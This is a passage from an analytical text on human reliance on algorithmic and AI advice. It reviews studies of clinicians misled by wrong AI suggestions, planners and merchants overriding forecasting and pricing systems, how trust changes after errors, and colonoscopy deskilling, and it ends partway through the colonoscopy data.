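A Swedish experiment on ear infections shows how large that part can be. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students. Participants classified each photograph as a normal eardrum, an acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. They first went through all the photographs without AI support, with 30 seconds for each, and then immediately repeated the task in a new order with probability scores attributed to an AI. One of the researchers had made up the scores, which were highest for the right diagnosis in 18 photographs and for a wrong one in three.

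Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the scores, though the paper's table of individual decisions implies a smaller rise, to about 70%. On the 18 photographs with correct advice, reported accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. On the three with wrong advice, it fell from 41% to 25%, which is worse than random guessing among three options.

With the advice on screen, participants were 58 points more accurate on the photographs with right advice than on the three with wrong advice. This is close to the 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. Participants had already been 26 points less accurate on those three photographs before they saw any advice. Right advice then added 16 points on the other photographs, and wrong advice took away 16 points on these three. Wrong advice therefore accounted for little more than a quarter of the gap. The proportions may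 have been different for the mammograms, but they cannot be calculated without unaided readings.

Participants gave the right diagnosis 322 times before seeing wrong advice, then abandoned it 174 times (54%). Some of these changes were probably guesses on a second viewing, since participants also abandoned 9% of their right answers when the advice agreed with them. Divided attention does not easily explain the rest, because everyone had already studied the photograph and committed to an answer. Participants more likely switched because they were unsure. On a six-point scale, their confidence in their unaided answers averaged 3.2 for the three photographs with wrong advice and 4.0 for the others.

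Other experiments that compared aided with unaided decisions also found that the same system can improve or worsen them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals by Küper and colleagues. Correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy well below the unaided level. "Ten times" presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. If someone had an even chance of being right, multiplying the odds by ten would raise that chance to 91%.

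*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a real system instead of invented advice. The system had performed well on images like those it was trained on, but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Forty qualified radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) and 54 students each judged three of the examinations, first alone and then with the system's diagnosis and a map of the image areas that had influenced it. The feedback improved accuracy, except when the system was wrong or when students judged images showing an injury or disease. Participants reported less trust in the system by the end.

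### How far experience protects clinicians

Wrong suggestions had less effect on more experienced readers in the mammography experiment, and seemed to have no effect on the most experienced readers in the aneurysm study. Those readers rated scans that triggered false alerts as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, both with and without the software. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 of 30 readings without the software and 14 with it. However, the aneurysm study had only nine readers, so each level of experience was represented by only a few people.

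The autism study by Leroy and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is even weaker. When the program suggested the wrong diagnosis, trainees were right 0% of the time (none of four decisions) and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time (four of six). The trained clinicians were slightly less accurate when the program was right (56%) than when it was wrong, so differences between the cases, or chance, must have had a large effect.

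The ear study had many more participants, and its results are less reassuring about experience.

| Clinical experience | Correct alone | Correct with wrong advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 points |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 points |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 points |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong advice misled less experienced doctors more often. They base this on a ratio that is roughly the number of times doctors abandoned a right answer after wrong advice, divided by the number of times they kept it. The ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors and 1.2 for those with five years' experience or less. But the most experienced group's accuracy fell by more percentage points than any other group's. These doctors had started with more right answers, so they had more to lose but still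 did best with wrong advice. The group had only 34 doctors, with three relevant photographs each, so neither comparison is precise.

Experience probably helps because it gives clinicians evidence to weigh against the advice. A radiologist who recognises a harmless variation in an artery has a reason to reject an alert, but a trainee who has never seen one may not. Deferring to the system can even be sensible for the trainee. The fictitious AI in the ear study was right on 86% of the photographs, while participants scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it every time. Doing so would mean following all of its wrong advice, but it may still be the right policy for someone who can't tell which advice is wrong.

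### When checking is as hard as diagnosing

A radiologist can check an AI's mark on an image by looking at the marked area, but advice from a language model can be much harder to check. If a chatbot suggests a diagnosis for a patient with fever, joint pain and a rash, a doctor has to weigh the symptoms and the alternatives to check it, which is most of the work of diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI support has improved detection in imaging more clearly than open-ended diagnosis, but notes that no trial has tested the idea.

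*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment on how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, while the others received the model's recommendations unaltered. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

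The physicians who received flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average.

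Both groups had access to the model, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice relative to good advice, not relative to no advice. It also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. It does show that a course on evaluating AI output was not enough to stop doctors from following the model's errors, even when they were free to ignore it and could consult other sources.

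People may also follow advice that they partly doubt. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, 59 nurses and nine physicians each saw 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The researchers had made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants trusted these about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 50% of them. They rejected 16% of the correct ones. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points accordingly, so they had evidence that the system was unreliable and an incentive to judge its advice carefully.

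This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people follow wrong advice simply because they think the system is superior. On average, participants did notice something was wrong, but they often didn't doubt the advice enough to reject it. Rejecting a recommendation may require more confidence than doubting it, especially for someone who has no better diagnosis to offer. However, participants didn't give their own diagnoses, so we can't tell how many of the errors they accepted they would have made anyway. Most were also nurses, whose work usually involves assessment and monitoring more than diagnosis.

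How often clinicians follow wrong advice depends on the task, their experience, the system's error rate and how easily they can check the advice, so it is unwise to quote a single figure. A low error rate gives users less reason to check, but a high one doesn't guarantee that they will reject the errors. The figure also depends on whether researchers count every wrong decision that matches the advice or only those that the advice changed.

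### Agreement is not the same as influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, compared these ways of counting in four medical studies with about 15,000 decisions. They report 330 clinicians, though the groups they describe add up to 314. In every study, clinicians made a first decision, saw the advice and then made a final decision. The researchers could therefore compare how often the final decisions matched the advice with how much the advice had changed the clinicians' decisions.

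Their influence index is the AI's agreement with the final decisions minus its agreement with the first decisions, with both figures adjusted for chance agreement. An index of zero means seeing the advice brought people no closer to it.

| Task | Clinicians | Final decisions that matched the AI | Decisions changed to match the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos of the gut | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
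| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| X-rays of the spine | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| MRI scans of the knee | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

The clinicians reading X-rays and those reading MRI scans agreed with the AI about equally often, but the advice influenced the X-ray readers far more. The MRI index may be somewhat too low, since the paper reports values between 0.03 and 0.18 for subgroups of the same readers. Still, the radiologists clearly changed few decisions.

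Clinicians can agree with AI advice often without being influenced by it. The MRI radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Each case was a yes-or-no question, so they would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right in 63% of cases (0.79 × 0.80) and both wrong in 4% (0.21 × 0.20), so they would agree 67% of the time even if the radiologists never saw the advice. The observed 71% agreement is therefore very weak evidence of whether the advice had any effect.

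Measures that start from the user's first decision are more informative because they separate accepting a correction from giving in to an error, which a single measure of switching would combine. Relative self-reliance is how often users who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often users who were wrong at first switched when the advice was right. In the ear study, relative self-reliance was 46% (148 of 322 cases) and relative AI reliance was 51% (784 of 1,530). Participants therefore accepted corrections only slightly more than half the time, and gave in to errors about as often.

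Campagner and colleagues calculated Hedman and colleagues' ratio for abandoning right answers. It was 0.30 or lower in all four studies, compared with 1.2 in the ear study, so clinicians in those four studies resisted wrong advice at least three times as often as they gave up a right answer to follow it. A similar ratio for the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer after right advice, was 1.9 for endoscopy and 6.9 for MRI, so ignoring good advice was a bigger problem for these clinicians than following bad advice.

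The order of events may explain part of the contrast with the mammography experiment. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists the suggestion without first asking for a decision, whereas all the clinicians in these four studies had already committed to one. But participants in the ear study had also committed first, and they still followed the wrong advice about half the time. Committing to an answer may help people resist wrong advice mainly when they are reasonably sure of it.

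Some of the researchers' other measures are harder to interpret. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, the score for appropriate reliance counts the case only if the clinician became more confident after seeing the advice. A radiologist who was already certain of the correct answer gets no credit. Low scores, such as 0.28 for the MRI study, may therefore partly reflect clinicians who did not need the advice.

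AI advice can strongly influence clinicians and still help them. When novices in the ECG study received a diagnosis without an explanation, they changed a quarter of their decisions, always to match the AI, and their influence index was 0.41, compared with 0.13 for experts. About 86% of the novices' changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The same readiness to defer would have made them less accurate if the AI had been wrong more often in those cases.

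## When planners overrule the system, and whether it helps

Production planners, buyers and shop managers often override their systems' recommendations. Their companies usually record the recommendation, the final decision and the sales that followed. A few have also run experiments that allowed overrides for some products and blocked them for others, which makes it possible to estimate how much the overrides helped or hurt.

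### Where a planner can step in

A factory's short-term plan is a chain of calculations, each using the result of the one before. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. The first step is to forecast demand from past demand. The master production schedule then sets out what each factory will make and when. Next, material requirements planning (MRP) works out which raw materials the factory needs, and job-shop scheduling puts the jobs in order.

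The dairy planner who knew about a supermarket promotion could have used that knowledge at any of these points. Raising the demand forecast would have made the system recalculate every later step. The planner could instead have raised production, ordered extra pots and lids, or moved yoghurt ahead of other products on the filling line. The later the change, the more the planner has to work out without the system's help, such as which other orders will now be late.

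One change can also set off others, so an override that makes sense for one order may do harm elsewhere in the plan. *The planning bullwhip*, a case study of an industrial company with a large backlog, describes planners at several levels who kept rescheduling orders and updating lead times (the time allowed for making or delivering something) to try to meet deadlines. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* reports that deliveries often stay late despite such efforts, as they did at first at the Swiss defence supplier Oerlikon Contraves.

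In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, Fransoo and Wiers (2008) compared planners' decisions with the system's proposals in a setting where the system's model represented reality adequately. The planners largely neglected the proposals, and they neglected them more when the planning problem was more complex.

This is surprising, because a computer's ability to handle many orders and machines at once should be most useful for complex problems. Azani and colleagues report that Fransoo and Wiers blame such adjustments mainly on information missing from the systems. Fransoo and Wiers suggest that planners could change the system's settings instead of its final plan if they received the necessary feedback. Complex plans are also harder to check, and a planner may prefer one that is easier to understand. The comparison shows that planners departed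 from the proposals, but not whether the factory did better or worse as a result.

### Cases corrected and cases spoiled

An override helps if it replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision, and does harm if it replaces a right recommendation with a wrong one. Over many cases:

change in correct decisions = cases corrected − cases spoiled

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 850 are right. A planner overrides 100 of them, correcting 30 wrong answers, replacing 60 right answers with wrong ones, and replacing 10 wrong answers with other wrong ones. That leaves 850 + 30 − 60 = 820 correct decisions, so accuracy has fallen from 85% to 82%.

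This planner is good at finding the system's mistakes. Of the recommendations the planner overrode, 40% were wrong, compared with 15% of all recommendations. The overrides still did harm, because the other 60% of the overridden recommendations were right. Breaking even gets harder as the system improves. If only 50 of its 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a planner equally good at finding errors would override about 13 wrong recommendations and 67 right ones.

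Counting cases treats all errors as equally costly, but they rarely are. If each correction saved €500 and each spoiled case cost €100, the planner's overrides would have saved the company a net €9,000, even though they made its decisions less accurate.

*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an FM Magazine article by four accounting researchers, examines a car-parts retailer whose managers could override a model's advice on which parts each shop should stock. In one product category, the managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations. They probably shouldn't have overridden the model in 38% of all decisions, so overriding was justified in only about 10%. In another 10% or so, they missed a chance to improve on the model.

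The managers therefore made nearly four unjustified overrides for each justified one. They made the right decision 53% of the time, while the model alone might have been right up to 81% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because in some of the 38% the model may also have been wrong and the manager may have changed its advice in the wrong direction. The researchers still see value in the managers' judgement, particularly for new parts with little sales history and parts with volatile demand. But the managers did not focus their overrides much on these parts. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one.

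The override rate alone, like the adherence rate, doesn't show whether users are making mistakes. Doctors in many hospitals override most of the alerts that prescribing software gives about drug interactions, allergies and doses. If 8 of every 100 alerts call for a different prescription, a doctor who overrides 90 may have accepted all 8 of those or overridden most of them. Unlike planning advice, drug alerts appear only when the software detects a possible danger. Because such dangers are rare, most alerts may be false, in which case a careful doctor will override most of them.

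### Two experiments with car-parts merchants

A company can't observe what it would have sold if it had followed a recommendation that its staff rejected. Field experiments instead estimate the effect of overrides by comparing products for which staff can override the system with similar products for which they can't.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants, the staff who manage its products, could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profit on products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it on mature and declining ones.

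A later experiment in spare-parts retailing had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than when the system ran without human intervention.

The difference may come from where the merchants intervened. Suppose a merchant hears that a rival shop is closing and rightly expects to sell 20% more brake pads. If the merchant raises the forecast, the algorithm can still calculate how many to stock by weighing the profit on each sale against the cost of unsold parts. A merchant who overrides the final decision has to make this calculation too, and may do it badly even with a correct view of demand.

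*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* uses theoretical models to compare asking people for a complete forecast with asking them only how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it lacks. In these models, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because people make random errors. A person who gives a complete forecast has to estimate everything, including what the algorithm already estimates well, and each part can introduce errors.

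The mix of products seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two experiments' results. Merchants did well with growing products in both, so a larger share of these in the later experiment could have turned a loss into a gain. But only 521 of its 17,476 products were in the growth stage, according to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix. Merchants' adjustments in that experiment also raised profit on established products with high gross margins, whereas in the earlier experiment they had reduced profit on mature products.

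Neither experiment directly compared changing forecasts with overriding decisions, and the tools and merchants may have differed in other ways. The stage at which merchants intervened is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the experiments don't prove it.

The appendix also sets out when adjusting a forecast makes it more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

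var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

If the adjustments don't change the average error much, they help only when cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). This is because adjustments add errors of their own, so they have to cancel more variance than they add. In the experiment, they added 2,361 to the variance but cancelled 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

An adjustment in the right direction can still be too large. If the system forecasts 100 sales of a product and the shop sells 120, raising the forecast by less than 40 brings it closer to actual sales. Raising it by 60 makes it worse, even though the merchant correctly expected higher sales.

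The 10% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 66% of the net gain in profit from the merchants' adjustments, and the top 20% accounted for 97%. Adjustments slightly reduced profit on some low-margin products. Yet the merchants adjusted 79% of established low-margin products, compared with 82% of established high-margin ones. The researchers estimate that the total gain would have been about 7% larger if the merchants had adjusted only the top 30% of products by margin.

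### Why raising a forecast tends to work out worse than cutting it

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved forecasts for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, particularly large ones, usually improved them.

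Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, found the same asymmetry in 30 million forecasts at a European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day. Planners' large increases were common but often inaccurate, while their large cuts were rarer but generally more accurate. Overall, the planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate.

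According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from the university where two of the researchers worked, planners adjusted only about 5% of the forecasts, and half of their changes were improvements. Planners tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the system had already accounted for. For example, a planner who expects a sunny weekend and adds 30% to the ice-cream forecast may be repeating a correction the system has already made. Agarwal and colleagues found the same kind of double counting among radiologists.

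Optimism is one explanation for the asymmetry. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues found signs of a general bias towards it in an earlier study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). Planners may also raise forecasts without any new information because they are afraid of running out of stock. A cut may be more likely to reflect something specific, such as the loss of a customer. Increases also have more room to go too far, because a planner can triple a forecast but can't cut it by more than 100%.

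Planners also adjust a forecast because the previous one had a large error, according to Fildes and Goodwin's *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024). Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers may react more strongly to such errors if the system is labelled "AI". One large error could reveal a flaw in the model, but it could also be bad luck, in which case adjusting the next forecast because of it only adds noise.

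These averages combine very different results. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites an earlier version of the 147,000-forecast study as finding accuracy improvements that ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across datasets. These figures appear to be the share of products whose forecasts improved. A company therefore can't assume that the average applies to its own planners.

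Researchers also disagree about when human judgement helps most. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, tested adjustments to forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. People's adjustments helped most with long-term forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high. The car-parts researchers in FM Magazine, by contrast, found managers more useful when demand was volatile. This may be because the two studies involve different kinds of uncertainty. A manager may be able to find out whether a new car model will create demand for a part, but nobody can predict random daily changes in sales.

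### Private information and how planners use it

Records of overrides often don't show the reasons for them. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that shop managers postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place others it did not. A manager who postpones an order might know that roadworks will keep customers away, want to keep the stockroom clear, be used to ordering on Fridays, or be too sure that the system is wrong. These reasons call for different responses from the company.

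The best reason for planners to override the system is that they have relevant information it lacks. KLU reports that, in the study of 30 million forecasts, the chance that a planner would improve a forecast rose from about 50% to more than 70% when the planner knew about something like a local event or a competitor's actions.

Skilled workers may also notice things that no one has recorded as data. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain and interviewed its workers. They found that the bakers overruled forecasts deliberately, using what they could sense and local circumstances that the system didn't account for.

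Private information does not guarantee better results. In *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, an earlier study of a bakery business, Fahse and Schmitt (2023) examined more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months and found that human intervention made the forecasts worse overall. The two findings are compatible, because a baker may know something useful on some days and still lose more accuracy through unnecessary changes on the others. Fildes and colleagues likewise found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The forecasters seemed to respond more to irrelevant or less informative cues.

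*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* suggests that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they know something extra. Suppose a planner always takes the midpoint. In an ordinary week, the system correctly forecasts 100 sales and the planner guesses 110, so the final forecast is 105. In a promotion week, the system still forecasts 100, but the planner knows about the promotion and correctly expects 160, so the final forecast is 130. The planner has given the system too little weight in the first week and too much in the second. Getting the average weight right would not fix this, because the planner needs to vary the weight from case to case.

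### Overrides that serve a different goal

An override may look like a mistake because the user and the system have different goals. Schmitt and colleagues found that the bakers also acted on motives that were central to their craft but had little to do with economic efficiency. For example, a baker might make more bread than the system forecasts because they think a good bakery shouldn't have empty shelves. This would increase the measured forecast error even if the baker predicted sales perfectly.

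At the car-parts retailer, FM Magazine reports, some shops belonged to the company and others to independent owners. Managers were no more likely to override the model for independent shops, but 37% of those overrides were downward, compared with 7% for company shops. The independent owners seemed more worried about cash, and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. The researchers found that giving in to pressure from these owners led to worse stocking decisions, because the shops often went without parts that would probably have sold. An owner who is short of cash might still prefer missing a sale to paying for stock that may sit on the shelf for months.

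Forecasters can also confuse what they expect to sell with what they want in stock. Fahimnia and colleagues explain that a forecast should estimate demand, while the later plan should allow for the service level, the target chance of not running out. Forecasters often raise their estimates to meet the service level even when instructed not to. In Fahimnia and colleagues' experiment with 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters, participants tended to forecast too much during promotions when the service-level target was high. The researchers found no compelling evidence that this effect depended on whether the product was perishable.

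Such caution can lead a company to allow for the same risk twice. The dairy's system forecast demand of 10,400 cases and added a safety margin of 500. If the planner had raised the forecast to 10,900 to be safe, the system would have added another 500, and the dairy would have had twice the intended margin. If planners entered the expected demand and the desired margin separately, the duplication would be easier to spot.

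### Habit and workload at Zara

Old habits can persist after a company introduces a new system, as they did with pricing at the fashion retailer Zara. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the managers who set Zara's prices in each country during clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, a system that recommended price cuts had increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. But in the autumn–winter 2010 campaign, managers followed only 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in franchise countries, where another company ran them.

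Before the system, managers usually cut a price if stock was selling too slowly to clear by the end of the sale. The system was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. If a shop has 100 coats and can sell 80 at €50 or all 100 at €35, the higher price brings in €4,000 and the lower one €3,500.

The managers often went on cutting prices as before. The system's median recommended price cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. For each extra week that the stock would last at the current rate of sales, managers were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the advice, which fits the old rule. Their bonuses depended on revenue, so a conflict between their interests and the system's goal doesn't easily explain their behaviour.

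Managers had also been in the habit of merging price categories (groups of products sold at the same price), which left them with fewer prices to set. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each additional price category raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points. In franchise countries it reduced the chance by 1.5 points, though the evidence was weaker. A heavier workload can thus make people return to an old shortcut or leave more of the work to the system.

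Zara changed the display rather than redesigning the recommendations to allow for managers who would follow only some of them. It first added a measure of managers' revenue relative to the original value of the stock, but this had no clear effect on adherence. A year later, it also showed each manager's result for the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 points relative to countries where Zara owned the shops. The managers who had followed the fewest recommendations changed the most.

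Revenue also improved as adherence rose, but Zara changed the display for all managers at once, so the researchers could not compare randomly chosen groups. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the recommendations themselves increased revenue.

### Overconfidence and the overrides worth keeping

People may override a system because they trust their own judgement too much, even if they don't think the system is bad. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that when people checking facts gave an AI's predictions too little weight, it was more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they lacked confidence in the AI. The same may be true of planners, but records of their overrides rarely include how confident they were.

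Experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando show that a company may be able to predict which overrides will do harm. An algorithm sets the default prices, and managers can lower them. The company can use its forecasts to estimate the difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's.

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) used these estimates to select the less promising half of the managers' proposed price changes. They blocked these changes for randomly chosen groups of products for 15 days, without telling the managers. The experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Blocking the changes raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because profit on these products was low to begin with.

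A second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked all the managers' price changes in the treatment group. Among products that managers had wanted to reprice, blocking the changes cut revenue by 38% and had no statistically significant effect on profit. But blocking the half of the changes with the better predictions reduced profit, so the managers were making some profitable changes that did not show up in the average.

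The researchers suggest that some of the harmful overrides stem from managers' overconfidence and their habit of setting the same discount in every country. A discount that suits Germany may be needlessly large in Italy, and the algorithm can set a different price for each. The useful overrides may come from managers' knowledge of fashion trends, combined with their freedom to exceed the algorithm's limits, such as a maximum price change per week. If a style suddenly goes out of fashion, a manager can cut its price at once, while the algorithm may have to do so in steps.

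Two weeks may be too short to judge a discount on clothes. Blocking the managers' price cuts left more stock unsold, and Zalando might later have had to sell it at an even lower price. The experiments give good evidence that some overrides are much better than others, but a company that wanted to block the worst ones would need to check the effect on profit over a whole season.

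## How long use changes trust and skill

People who use a system for months see how some of its advice turns out, and this changes how much they trust it. Long use can also change their skills, because they get less practice at whatever the system does for them.

### What users can learn from outcomes

Suppose a planner thinks a new system is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 70% of the time). Each right answer is 9/7 times as likely from a good system, so it multiplies the odds that the system is good by about 1.29. Each wrong answer is a third as likely from a good system (10% versus 30%), so it divides the odds by three. After 18 right answers and two wrong ones, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the system is good.

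One mistake outweighs four right answers here, so it can be reasonable to lose a lot of trust after an error. But the planner can rely on this calculation only if they learn of the system's successes as reliably as its failures. Doctors often don't, because their own decisions determine which outcomes they see.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a doctor who gets advice from a machine on whether to perform biopsies. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine's judgement is better or worse than their own. Only a biopsy shows whether the machine was right about a patient, so the doctor updates their belief about the machine after each biopsy but learns nothing from patients who don't have one. The researchers call this verification bias.

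An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer, and the doctor performs a biopsy if the combined evidence puts the chance of cancer at 10% or more. The doctor is right about 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of those without. A good machine would be right about 90% of each group, and a poor one about 70%. When the doctor and machine disagree, the doctor does best to follow the machine if it is more likely to be good than poor, and otherwise to follow their own judgement.

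If the machine is in fact good and the doctor starts by following it, this is what happens with 1,000 patients:

| | Machine advises a biopsy | Machine advises against one |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer (100 patients)** | 90: the biopsy finds cancer | 10: the doctor doesn't find out |
| **No cancer (900 patients)** | 90: the biopsy finds no cancer | 810: the doctor doesn't find out |

The doctor sees the machine get 90 patients right and 90 wrong. It also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but nobody checked them, so they don't affect the doctor's trust. Each error lowers that trust more than four successes raise it, so the doctor stops trusting the machine and goes back to their own judgement.

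The doctor now performs biopsies on the 260 patients they suspect of having cancer. The machine would have cleared many of these patients, so the doctor now sees some of its correct all-clears. The machine is right about 234 of the 260, and the doctor's trust recovers. But once the doctor follows the machine again, the false alarms return and trust falls again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this wavering never ends if few enough patients need the biopsy, which for machines this accurate means fewer than about a third.

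A poor machine can also win a user's lasting trust. Suppose a surgeon operates only on patients who are at least 80% likely to have a disease, in a clinic where 80% of patients have it. The operation reveals whether the patient was ill. The surgeon and the machines are as accurate as in the last example, but this time the surgeon has the poor machine. If the surgeon follows it for 1,000 patients, they will operate on 560 who have the disease and 60 who don't. They see more than nine successes for every error, and never learn that 240 of the patients the machine cleared were ill. A surgeon who had relied on their own judgement at first would probably have noticed that the machine was wrong 30% of the time. Luck in the first few cases can therefore determine whether the surgeon comes to trust the machine permanently.

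The doctor with the good machine could have learned that it was good from the biopsy results alone. Half of the biopsies that a good machine recommends find cancer, compared with about a fifth for a poor machine. The doctor in the model mistakenly counts false alarms against the machine while giving it no credit for the patients it cleared. Someone who kept records and compared the rates could avoid this mistake. The model shows that users can get stuck with a wrong belief, but not how often they do.

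### Losing trust after an error

People can also misjudge an algorithm when they do see its results. In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which introduced the term, participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future predictions or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

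It can be reasonable to judge a person's bad forecast differently from an algorithm's, because the person may learn from the mistake while a fixed formula will repeat it. But this hardly justifies betting on the human after seeing the algorithm do better, unless there is some reason to think the human will overtake it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, so aversion seems to depend partly on how much control they have.

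The circumstances of people's work may keep them from learning whether a machine makes better decisions than they do, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains in an account of the biopsy model. A company therefore can't conclude that its staff are averse to algorithms just because they regularly overrule a system.

Sales forecasters usually get better feedback than the doctor, because they see the actual sales whichever forecast they used. A 2026 study by Finnegan McKinley and colleagues, described by Walton College, examined how forecasters respond to a system's errors. The researchers ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. People lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low. When a system performed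 poorly, they adjusted its forecasts more if it was labelled "AI", even if it was no less accurate than a traditional model. McKinley's explanation is that people react more strongly when AI performs poorly because they expect more from it.

The experiments are probably better evidence of the label's effect than the retailer's data, because the retailer changed its forecasting method as well as the name. Rebekah Brau, another of the researchers, warns that such a change can disrupt planning processes that a company has tuned over time and make stock levels more volatile.

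Forecasters made smaller adjustments as the systems improved, which the researchers take to show that people can detect improvement. The smaller adjustments don't necessarily mean that forecasters trusted the systems more. A forecaster who always corrects for half of the last error will add 20 units after a shortfall of 40 and 5 after a shortfall of 10, even if their opinion of the system hasn't changed.

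### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer, and a common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

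Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those done on software-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of about 28 years' experience.

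| Period | Software | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

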